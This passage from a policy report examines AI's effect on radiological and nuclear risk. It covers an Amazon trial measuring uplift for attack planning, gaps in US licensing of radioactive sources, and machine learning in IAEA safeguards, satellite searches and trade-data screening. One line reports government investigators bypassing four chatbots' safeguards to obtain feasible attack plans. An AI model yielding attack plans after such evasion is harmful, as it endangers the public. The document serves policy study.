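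The argument also depends on the knowledge barrier being low, but still high enough for AI to help. If almost anyone could already use a search engine to work out what to do, AI would add nothing. So it matters whether people with little training plan better with a model than without one.

### The Amazon trial

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested this in a controlled trial published in July 2026. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 120 people in the radiological part had taken at least one college course that touched on radiation but had not completed a degree in physics or a related field.

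Some participants used an unreleased AI model from the start. Others had only ordinary internet search, and some of them returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. This let the trial measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Gupta and colleagues would call the uplift material only if the model raised at least one score by a tenth or more of its scale in both comparisons, and by more than chance would explain.

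Only the radiological plans met this standard, and a summary in the paper describes them as "slightly above" the threshold. The effect was clearest when people used the model from the start. Technical experts gave those plans an average 28% chance of spreading material as intended, compared with 17% for plans that participants wrote alone and then revised with the model.

The trial also shows that a model's apparent expertise is a poor measure of uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 68% of the radiological cases they assessed and 69% of the chemical ones, but the chemical plans showed no material uplift. Without a comparison group, the radiological and chemical results would have looked equally worrying.

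This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that AI changes little. If knowledge were no obstacle, the people with a search engine should have done as well as those with the model. But the trial measured only planning. Nobody tried to get a radioactive source, and the specialists had to guess how each plan would turn out. Their guesses look high, since they gave the model-assisted radiological plans an average 21% chance of mass casualties, while none of the 42 real plots caused 100 casualties. Part of the gap arises because the task counted exposing 100 people to dangerous radiation as success, whether or not anyone died.

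The trial also gives limited support to worries that AI could help large numbers of untrained people. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education from the radiological part because they thought such people could not act on a model's instructions. If they are right, the group that AI could help is smaller than the general public, though still much larger than the group of specialists.

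Amazon then trained the model further to resist such requests and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but they do not give the new scores. The retest shows that safeguards can work against ordinary users, but they might not stop someone determined to get around them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported in November 2026 that GAO investigators had bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained feasible plans for attacks, none of them radiological, in less than 12 hours each.

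The nuclear part of the trial found no material uplift, but it covered acquiring and smuggling fissile material, not designing or making a weapon.

### What other developers have tested

No other developer is known to have published a controlled trial of radiological uplift. OpenAI's 2024 tests of o1 combined nuclear and radiological questions and had no comparison group. The NNSA has not published its findings on Claude. OpenAI now prioritizes nuclear over radiological research because it expects nuclear attacks to be much more severe.

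That is a reasonable priority, but most of OpenAI's reasons for not tracking nuclear risk do not apply to dirty bombs, which need neither fissile material nor secret design information. Amazon's trial suggests that a company can measure radiological uplift without access to secrets. Their scale would be a better reason to leave dirty bombs out, since GAO's estimates of $30 billion and 1,500 deaths are both below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm. Both estimates are far above the lower threshold in OpenAI's legal framework, but that framework still has no radiological tier.

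### Licensing and the American audits

If the main obstacle is getting a strong radioactive source, controls on these sources are the most useful. Users need a licence, which limits the type and amount of material they may hold. Regulators sort sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The NRC requires extra security for categories 1 and 2, but not for category 3, which can still injure people.

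GAO has found gaps in American controls on radioactive material for almost twenty years. PBS (2007) reported that undercover investigators had ordered a large amount of radioactive material, then cancelled the order before delivery. In 2014, after visiting 33 industrial sites, GAO reported weaknesses in how companies stored their radioactive sources. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (GAO, 2022) described how investigators used fraudulent licences to buy radioactive material from two American vendors.

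The 2022 test suggests one way AI could affect access to radioactive material as well as knowledge, since language models and image generators are good at producing convincing documents. World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud* reports that GAO wanted the NRC to make vendors verify category 3 licences immediately, and to make the licences harder to alter or forge. This remedy would work however convincing a document looked.

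The NRC said it took the recommendations seriously and proposed a rule to strengthen licensing. But a later audit, GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, found that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO made between 2012 and 2024. The commissioners had voted not to proceed with a draft rule on category 3 material, and in June 2024 the NRC confirmed that nearly all related work had stopped. GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the changes, including central tracking of category 3 sources. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed.

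This stems from a disagreement about what counts as harm. GAO found that American agencies largely agree about the threat and the weaknesses, but differ over how much weight to give economic losses, clean-up costs and lost access to property. A regulator that looks mainly at radiation injuries can reasonably conclude that category 3 sources need less protection. Goiânia and the 2019 hospital accident suggest that this approach leaves out most of the damage.

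### Lost and stolen sources

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. The database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
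| Unknown | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. Over the whole period, about 55% of thefts happened during authorised transport, and in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material.

Most of these incidents have little to do with terrorism. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) says that most trafficking was opportunistic and that, where investigators found a motive, it was mainly money. Some sellers offered material that was not radioactive. A few cases in the past decade appeared better organised and involved people with a criminal record.

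The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how dangerous the missing material is. Of the 20 thefts reported for 2024, 18 involved sources in categories 4 and 5, which are unlikely to harm anyone, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The authorities recovered the other two. But a category 2 source, which matters more than many weak ones, went missing in a separate incident and had not been recovered when the state reported it.

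Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Some of the rest may have had nothing to report, and some may not have noticed a loss. Radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards find some of the sources that owners fail to report.

### Replacing the strongest sources

Replacing a radioactive source with a machine removes the need to guard the source. An X-ray machine produces radiation only while it is switched on, so a thief who stole one would get no radioactive material. Hospitals can use X-ray machines to treat donated blood, instead of the high-activity sources that many have used. France and Norway have replaced all of their sources for treating blood. In 2018 the US Congress set a goal of replacing the American ones by the end of 2027, through a voluntary NNSA programme that helps pay for the new machines.

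Replacement is harder in poorer countries, where many hospitals lack the reliable power supply and skilled maintenance needed for radiotherapy machines that use electricity instead of a radioactive source. A radioactive source may be these hospitals' only practical way to treat cancer, and patients would die if it were removed too early. Replacement also leaves an old source that somebody has to collect and store securely. The Goiânia clinic left its old machine behind when it moved to new premises.

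## Machine learning in IAEA safeguards

IAEA safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, but not the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. Inspectors have to establish that a state has not diverted any of the nuclear material it declared, and that its declarations are complete, with no secret plant or undeclared stock.

The machine learning that inspectors use today mostly helps them check declared material, because that is what their cameras, seals and records cover. It saves a lot of labour but is much less help in finding undeclared plants.

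### How inspectors check declared material

A plant's operator measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves, the state reports the figures, and the IAEA compares them with its own measurements. For plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, analysts then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

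A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 119 kg has 1 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF). If the combined measurement error could be 2 kg either way, that kilogram may be only measurement error. At a plant ten times the size, the same percentage errors would come to 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Accounting alone therefore can't rule out a diversion at a very large plant.

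Items such as fuel assemblies are easier to check, because inspectors can count them and measure a random sample. If a state had tampered with 20 of 200 containers, measuring 21 at random would give about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Between visits, cameras record what happens around the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also send material samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces for dust, which can contain HEU particles even in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel.

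The timing of inspections depends on how quickly a state could use the material. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium still inside used fuel and a year for low enriched or natural uranium. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days the agency estimates it takes to turn HEU metal into weapon components, so a well-prepared state could have them ready before inspectors noticed the loss.

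The IAEA also decides how much effort each state needs. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts work out every path by which a state could get material for a weapon. They class a path as near term if it would take two years or less and long term if five years or more. Shorter paths and those involving more sensitive material get more inspection. To keep the time estimates consistent, experts from member states helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times. If AI made secret programmes faster, these standard times would be too long, and the IAEA would inspect some states less than its own rules require.

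### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors concentrated almost entirely on declared material. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly accounted for the declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered Iraq's secret enrichment programme, part of which was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections had not covered.

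More frequent visits to the declared material would not have found this programme, but they might have caught the crash programme of August 1990, because Iraq planned to take the HEU for it from research reactor fuel already under safeguards. The Iraqi case therefore tested both the verification of declared material and the search for undeclared work, and it exposed a much larger gap in the latter.

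The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to close that gap. A state that accepts a protocol has to tell the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often within 24 hours, and take environmental samples there. But the protocol is voluntary, and in June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force.

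The IAEA can eventually draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The EU (2026) told the IAEA board in June that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. The agency therefore does not yet vouch for the absence of secret nuclear work in most states.

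### Why the agency wants automation

The IAEA's figures for 2023 show how much evidence inspectors collect in a year.

| Activity in 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 565 |
| Environmental samples | 600 |
| Commercial satellite images bought | 1,768 |

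If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, the cameras would produce about 72 million pictures a year, nearly all of them showing nothing of interest.

The pressure on IAEA safeguards comes more from the growing volume of data, new types of reactor and a tight budget than from the number of inspections, which is not growing quickly. In 2024 the IAEA carried out just over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, describes its work as more "financially strained than ever before" in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026). The department's registered equipment cost more than €259 million, and the department expects that from the late 2020s replacement costs will exceed past contributions.

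The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but better tools depend heavily on voluntary support from member states. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists AI tools among the 17 capabilities for which the Department of Safeguards most needs outside support. It also announces SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI and set rules for it.

The next table separates the tools that inspectorates already use from those they are still developing or seeking.

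| Task | Input | Stage | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in surveillance pictures | Camera images | Authorised at seven facilities in Canada and validated at one in Japan by mid-2025 | Much less review time |
| Finding relevant events with a model that inspectors train | Camera images | European inspectors started introducing it in 2026 | 98% fewer events to review |
| Checking used fuel with a robot | Images of the fuel's glow | Robot in use, new vision software in development | More accurate checks, less radiation exposure |
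| Reading paper declarations | Scanned documents | In use | Less typing |
| Recognising man-made particles | Microscope images | Ability still sought | None yet |
| Monitoring processes in advanced reactors | Sensor readings | Ability still sought | None yet |

### Reviewing surveillance pictures

Video review has the best published results. The main European tool is the Next Generation Model Trainer, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed with inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) explains that an ordinary image model is not enough because no ready-made model recognises the relevant equipment, what matters differs greatly between facilities, and labelling pictures by hand takes a long time.

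Their solution is to train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest:

1. A large vision model, already trained on other pictures, converts each surveillance image into a list of numbers that describes its content.
2. An inspector labels a few images as relevant or irrelevant.
3. A small classifier learns to separate the two groups.
4. The software picks out the images whose labels would teach the classifier most, and the inspector labels those too. This is called active learning.
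5. The software copies each label to similar images, so the inspector doesn't have to label them all.

The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that an AI tool can cut the events needing close review at an installation from 700 in six months to 11. The figures come from real inspection work. The centre adds that the tool still finds every relevant event, but it doesn't say how many relevant events were in its tests. If a tool found 30 out of 30 such events, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

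Inspectors could make a miss less likely by reviewing more events. If they set the classifier to flag 50 events for review instead of 11, they would still avoid 93% of the work. This would usually be worthwhile, because missing a diversion is much worse than wasting a few minutes.

The IAEA has its own object-detection software and plans to add the European tool to the same review system. Training one model per camera suits a fixed view, but the models will need attention whenever an operator rearranges a hall or changes the equipment. This may be one reason such tools have spread slowly. Schiff and Ashtakala also see a gap between the IAEA's pilot programmes and larger-scale use.

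### Used fuel, particles and plant data

Used fuel stored under water gives off a blue glow, called Cherenkov light, because its radiation sets electrons moving faster than light travels in water. Inspectors photograph the glow from above to confirm that an object in the pond is used fuel. It is harder to detect a "partial defect", in which part of a fuel assembly is missing or has been replaced.

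The IAEA has authorised a partly autonomous robot for both tasks and has used it at several facilities. The robot shortens the time staff spend near the pond, which reduces their radiation dose. An Australian support programme has developed computer-vision software to help it work more independently. The IAEA reports that the robot makes verification more accurate, but gives no error rates. The agency still lists efficient partial-defect checks with a "next generation device" among its top priorities for outside help.

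Image classifiers would be well suited to analyzing environmental samples. A sample can contain huge numbers of dust particles, only a few of which came from nuclear work. A classifier could learn from electron-microscope pictures to pick out particles that look man-made, and a laboratory would then measure their composition. The IAEA is seeking this ability but does not yet describe it as a working tool. A mistake by the classifier would be less serious here than in video review, as long as the laboratory's measurement decides the finding, but the laboratory would never measure a particle that the classifier missed.

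Process monitoring matters most for advanced reactors that use liquid fuel or large numbers of small fuel pebbles, because inspectors cannot count fuel assemblies in them. Software could learn the normal pattern of temperatures, flows and radiation levels, then flag departures from it. False alarms would be a serious problem. A plant with 100 sensors, each read once an hour, would produce 876,000 readings a year, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 876 false alarms. Combining readings from several sensors before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, provided the sensors' errors were independent.

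Some processing of plant data is already automated. The IAEA authorised a joint review package with the European Commission for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025, and built a first prototype of a near-real-time version for Finland's underground repository. These systems collect and organise sensor data, but the agency does not present them as machine learning, and they should not count as evidence that AI can recognise a diversion.

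### Language models for documents and open sources

The safeguards department has introduced a chatbot that runs on an offline language model, so staff can use it without sending information to an outside company. Its stated purpose is administrative support. Another tool extracts information from paper declarations, which reduces manual data entry. Machine learning also helps the department collect and rank public information, including material relevant to trade and satellite searches.

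A future model might compare a state's declaration with its earlier ones, inspection reports and scientific publications in several languages. This could help check whether the declaration is complete, for example by finding research that a laboratory has published on a subject the state never declared. The IAEA wants better multilingual processing inside its air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside systems.

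The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside speakers and experts, warns that language models inevitably produce some plausible but false answers. It recommends systems that retrieve and cite the original documents so an analyst can check each answer. Its statement that AI "does not reason" is outdated, but the advice about citations still applies because even a very capable model can misread a declaration.

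### Training without examples of diversion

There are almost no confirmed examples of diversion on which to train a model. Video tools partly avoid this problem because they only have to detect events such as the movement of a fuel container, and there are plenty of ordinary movements to train them on. An inspector then checks whether the state declared the movement.

An anomaly detection model learns from normal operation, so it does not need examples of diversion. But most unusual events are repairs, faulty sensors or changes of schedule. The model might also miss a diversion carried out during work that looks routine.

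The workshop suggests that developers create artificial examples, as long as they also test the resulting model under real conditions. But a model trained this way learns what its designers imagined a diversion would look like. Staged exercises at real facilities would be a better test, although they are expensive and the organisers would still have to imagine how someone would cheat.

A government might also adapt once it knew how inspectors used AI, which is a reason to keep several independent kinds of evidence. A state that deceived a video model would still have to produce consistent accounts, leave the seals intact and pass inspections at times it could not predict. That protection would weaken if member states treated the time saved by AI as a reason to pay for fewer inspections.

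The published results on AI in safeguards are mainly about hours saved. These savings raise the chance of detecting cheating only if inspectors use the time for something useful, such as more unannounced visits. The results also come from declared facilities, whereas the detection index in Allison and Herzog's model is about secret programmes. A 98% cut in video review therefore doesn't justify raising that index by a similar amount.

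### Explaining a finding to a state

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the state to explain it. If the explanation isn't good enough, the matter can go to the IAEA's 35-member board, which can report the state to the UN Security Council. The state can dispute the evidence at each stage, and a model's rating of an event as 97% suspicious would persuade only people who already trust the model.

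Alarms from video are easy to explain because the model directs an inspector to a picture, and the picture is the evidence. Likewise, an inspector can read two documents that a language model flags as contradictory. It is much harder to explain an alarm that depends on a slight pattern across hundreds of sensors, especially if no single reading looks wrong. The IAEA could use such an alarm to decide where to send inspectors, but would need physical evidence before accusing anyone.

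The workshop recommends considering smaller, more transparent models for tasks such as sorting text, though they may be less accurate, as the simpler classifier for seismic events was. A similar loss of accuracy could be worth accepting in safeguards where the output might become part of a dispute. A tool that only sets the order of an inspector's work can be more opaque.

Suspicion about AI can damage the IAEA even when its evidence comes from people. Director General Rafael Grossi has denied that the agency works from "some mysterious AI platform" and blindly follows its conclusions, according to Citizen Portal. He described AI as a way to filter and order information, and said human inspectors draw the conclusions.

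### Human review, confidentiality and data ownership

The workshop report also concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people must validate its outputs. The Joint Research Centre promises full human oversight of its video tool. But an inspector who reviews only the 11 events the software selects never looks closely at the other 689. Regularly checking a random sample of the rejected events would make this oversight more meaningful.

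Confidentiality limits which AI systems the agency can use. States give the agency commercial secrets and details of sensitive plants on the understanding that it will protect them. This is why the chatbot is offline, the network is air-gapped, and the Joint Research Centre chose to train its models in a secure environment. These limits may keep inspectors from using the strongest commercial models, but companies now publish capable models that the IAEA could run on its own computers.

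Member states support better safeguards technology, but they have said less in public about AI. The EU's June statement backed the IAEA's efforts to become more efficient but did not mention AI, although the EU is helping to build one of the main tools. Governments that the IAEA inspects also supply much of its equipment and software. A state on poor terms with a supplier could reasonably ask who has tested the software and who can change it.

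Data ownership is the least settled of these matters. The agency plans a single platform for its safeguards data, with clear policies and role-based access. Its published plans do not specify whether it may use one state's images to train a model for use in another state. The European approach of one model per camera makes the question less urgent, since each classifier can stay with the facility whose pictures trained it. A shared model would probably need fewer new labels at each site, but it might also carry information about one country's plants into another's inspections.

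## Finding undeclared sites and illicit purchases

Inspectors can only use cameras and seals at plants they know about. To find others, governments and independent researchers have to search from outside, using satellite images, publications and records of what a programme buys.

Undeclared nuclear sites and illicit purchases are extremely rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometres, or some 160 million squares 100 metres across, and the small centrifuge plant that Kemp describes would fit in one of them. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless square in 10,000 would raise about 16,000 false alarms. Trade records pose the same difficulty, because a secret programme's purchases are a tiny share of a country's imports. Most successful searches have therefore started from a tip or a known example.

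### Training a model to find a site

Engineers need pictures of known sites and pictures of similar places without one to train an image model to find one type of site. The most informative published test concerns air-defence missile sites, not nuclear plants. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area the size of Portugal that contained 16 known sites.

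1. They trained a model on pictures of 101 missile sites elsewhere in China, and on 404 pictures of places five kilometres from those sites.
2. The model scored 19.7 million overlapping pictures of the search area.
3. Software grouped neighbouring high scores into 354 candidate sites.
4. Further models, which had learned to recognise launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, examined each candidate. A small neural network then combined their results.

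| Method | Sites found, out of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 16 | about 2,100 |
| New model, without the fourth step | 16 | 338 |
| With the fourth step, missing no sites | 16 | 39 |
| With the fourth step, best overall balance | 15 | 11 |

The fourth step matters because even an accurate detector makes many errors over a large area. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a typical detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. Their own results probably overstate performance somewhat, since they tried more than 200 combinations of methods and chose the one that performed best on the same 16 sites. Although it found all 16, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

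Even so, this kind of search saves analysts a lot of time. With the earlier model, an analyst needed about 42 minutes to review 2,100 candidates, 81 times faster than searching the whole area by eye. If the rate of 39 false alarms per 90,000 square kilometres held across China, a search of the entire country would produce about 4,200 false alarms, which an analyst could dismiss in an hour and a half.

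That speed depends on analysts being able to tell a missile site from a false alarm at a glance. They often cannot do this with a possible enrichment plant, which may look like an ordinary industrial building from above. Ruling out each false alarm might take days of research or a request for an inspection. There are also far fewer than 101 known enrichment plants to learn from, and they have no standard layout.

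### Uranium mills and other nuclear sites

Some earlier stages of nuclear work are easier to see. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eyes on U* (2019) argues that researchers pay too little attention to uranium mining and milling, which can offer clues about a country's production of fissile material. *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites From Open Source Satellite Images* concludes from earlier research that nothing in a satellite image uniquely identifies a uranium mine. Mills, which extract uranium from ore, are more promising targets. But a country can mill uranium entirely for civil use, so finding an undeclared mill would only help analysts decide where to look next.

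Research on models for other nuclear sites is at an early stage. Lee and Song (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets*, trained a model on images of well-known nuclear complexes and tested it on other nuclear facilities. It learned to outline buildings and other artificial structures, which could save an analyst time at a site already under suspicion. Outlining structures at a suspected site is much easier than finding an unknown site in a whole country. Allison and Herzog report early promise in using AI with thermal images, but say fully automatic detection is still difficult.

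Intelligence agencies may have better tools than academics, but they seem slow to use them. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, says the United States has been trying to automate image analysis for more than sixty years. It considers the technology mature, but says American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to examine images.

### How people found Natanz and the Chinese silos

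The public discovery of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant began with a tip from an exiled opposition group. On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran told a press conference in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, according to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). The group thought Natanz was a fuel factory. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, then studied satellite images and other sources and judged that it was more likely a centrifuge plant. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003.

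Governments may have known about Natanz before anyone announced it. Arms Control Wonk (2006) argues that American intelligence knew Iran had a secret centrifuge programme and was already watching the excavation there. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe Israeli intelligence gave the exiles their information.

AI would probably have added little at Natanz. Construction began in 2001, and a model that compares images over time could have flagged such a large excavation within weeks. But it would also have flagged many mines, factories and housing projects. Analysts needed other information to know that Natanz mattered, and once they had it, they could study the site without AI.

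China's missile silos are a better case for AI. They broke no treaty, since China is a nuclear-weapon state, but finding them was a similar task. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) explains that Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a missile training area, where inflatable domes covered new silos. Other researchers then looked for the same domes elsewhere. Decker Eveleth found about 120 silos near Yumen after he and Jeffrey Lewis spent weeks studying satellite photographs, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021). Korda found a second field near Hami, and a US Air Force institute publicised a third. The three fields had room for 320 silos.

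Once Kristensen had found the first domes, a model could have done the rest of the search. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, relied on almost daily images from the company Planet, because the Yumen field covered about 700 square miles and a typical high-resolution image covers only 30. They first thought that construction had started after February 2021, then found that they had overlooked some work from March 2020. Software that checked every new image might therefore have found the field up to 15 months before they announced it in June 2021, though somebody would still have had to work out that the domes were worth looking for.

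Satellites have improved since then. Korda reports that some companies can photograph the whole world every day in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. Radar satellites can also see at night and through cloud, and software can compare two radar images to show that vehicles or construction have disturbed a road.

But better images do not necessarily reveal a building's purpose. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground Iranian nuclear site that analysts already knew about. In November, *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported on another complex, and noted that the images do not show what the complex is for or confirm any link to the nuclear programme.

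### Reading papers and spotting forgeries

Language models might help to establish a site's purpose, because they can process technical papers, patents, tenders and local news in many languages. A model could connect a laboratory's publications with a company's purchases, or detect that a group of scientists has stopped publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the work had become secret. Scientists also stop publishing because they retire, move or lose funding, so a model used to detect such gaps would raise many false alarms.

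There is little published evidence on how often language models find real leads in nuclear searches. But the models clearly save time on translation and summaries, which matters because few analysts both have nuclear expertise and read Persian or Korean.

Fabricated evidence was a danger long before AI. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The alleged purchase had been part of the American case against Iraq, and the United States invaded later that month. The IAEA exposed the forgery by comparing the documents with genuine ones. This kind of check may find fewer mistakes in AI-made forgeries.

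Korda warns that manipulated satellite images and deepfakes could make open-source analysis less reliable. Jingjie He adds in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) that opponents can attack the AI systems that analyse the images. The best protection is probably to compare independent sources, such as images from two companies and a record that neither controls, but a government in a crisis may not have time to do this. Good forgeries also make it easier for a guilty state to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

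### The Khan network

A programme's purchases also leave evidence, but A.Q. Khan's network showed how hard it can be to piece together. Khan first bought equipment in Europe for Pakistan's centrifuges, and from the late 1980s the network supplied his foreign customers through middlemen and workshops on several continents. Each exporter or customs service saw only a few of the deals, and many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses.

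American and British intelligence followed the network for years, with the help of informants inside it. In October 2003 they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy. It was carrying centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, whose owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

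So informants rather than trade statistics exposed the network. But the case persuaded governments that they needed to look for patterns across many countries. Allison and Herzog credit the case with prompting new ways of combining trade, shipping and network data. In 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most states had no effective system for doing so at the time.

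### What trade records contain

A bill of lading, the document that accompanies a shipment, usually names the sender and the recipient, describes the goods, and gives their weight, ship and ports. Companies collect and sell these records. Official trade statistics cover more countries but normally give only totals, without naming companies. Company registers add the names of owners and directors, so an analyst can see when two apparently separate importers belong to the same person.

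Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that each state decides whether to publish its customs data. North Korea publishes none, so analysts have to rely on what its trading partners report.

Customs codes are too coarse to identify most nuclear goods. Nelson explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that governments designed the codes to collect import taxes. A code might cover all pumps of a certain kind, while export controls apply only to those above a certain performance, which the code almost never records. Depleted uranium has its own code, but most controlled goods share theirs with ordinary products. Exporters also choose the code themselves and can easily get it wrong.

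*Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* deals with this by estimating, for 17 types of goods, the chance that trade under a given code is the controlled item and the chance that the item is for nuclear use. If these were, hypothetically, 10% and 5%, only 0.5% of the trade under that code would be nuclear-related, and most of that would be for lawful civil programmes.

Nelson suggests training a classifier on past exports to learn how licensed goods differ from others with the same code in value, weight, quantity and destination. Licensed goods made up only 2.7% of American exports by value in 2018, so the training data would need rebalancing. Nelson had not tested the method on real data. The method would probably be better at finding honest exporters who failed to apply for a licence than at finding smugglers, because all its training examples would come from companies that had declared their goods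 correctly.

### Searching trade records for nuclear buyers

The most detailed published trial comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), two American non-profit organisations. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes three methods, each with a different purpose.

Network analysis starts from companies that governments have already identified. In a study of Pakistan, C4ADS took 55 such companies, found their foreign suppliers, and looked for other Pakistani customers of the same suppliers. From 36,000 shipments it produced a list of 3,080 new companies "of concern". The US government later added at least six of them to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The government doesn't list every company it suspects, so it may suspect more than six. But most of the 3,080 were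 probably innocent, since suppliers of industrial equipment have many legitimate customers.

The second method uses a model to recognise known companies when their names are spelled differently. The model also looks at addresses, goods and trading partners. It roughly doubled the number of shipments that analysts could link to known companies. In one week it flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments, and analysts found only two false positives after about an hour's review. This is a strong result, but recognising known companies is much easier than finding a new buyer, which Arterburn and colleagues say the model does not do well.

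To look for new buyers, the researchers used an autoencoder, an anomaly-detection model that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme, so it rebuilt ordinary records well and made larger errors on unfamiliar ones. From 4.3 million rows of data it produced 50 leads, and four of the companies it found were later added to the Entity List. It also flagged a company that network analysis had missed because the company had no recorded trade with known buyers. The US government later acted against two of that company's foreign suppliers.

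Four confirmed companies from 50 leads is an impressive rate when illicit buyers are so rare. But nobody knows how many the model missed. Any that governments had not yet identified were in its training data as examples of normal trade, so it may have learned to treat some of them as ordinary. Later listings are also an imperfect check, because American officials may have been using the same records. Edwin Lyman, quoted in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, said the study had identified "certain limited cases" where machine learning is useful. His assessment is fairer than the study's suggestion that evading detection may one day be impossible.

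Anomalies in trade data can easily be mistaken for offences. In a study of another treaty, *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) used similar methods on 100,000 trade records and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. The main check was that the model detected a jump in very large shipments when American law changed in 2021. This shows that the model can detect unusual trade, but not how many of the 1,288 shipments were illegal.

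All these studies used fairly simple models. Current language models could also read descriptions of goods and search company registers in several languages, tasks that took up much of the analysts' time in the C4ADS work. This might make it practical to investigate all 3,080 companies instead of a few dozen.

### North Korea after the UN panel

Finding illicit trade is useful only if somebody acts on it. From 2009, a UN panel of experts reported to the Security Council on breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions stayed in force. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it.

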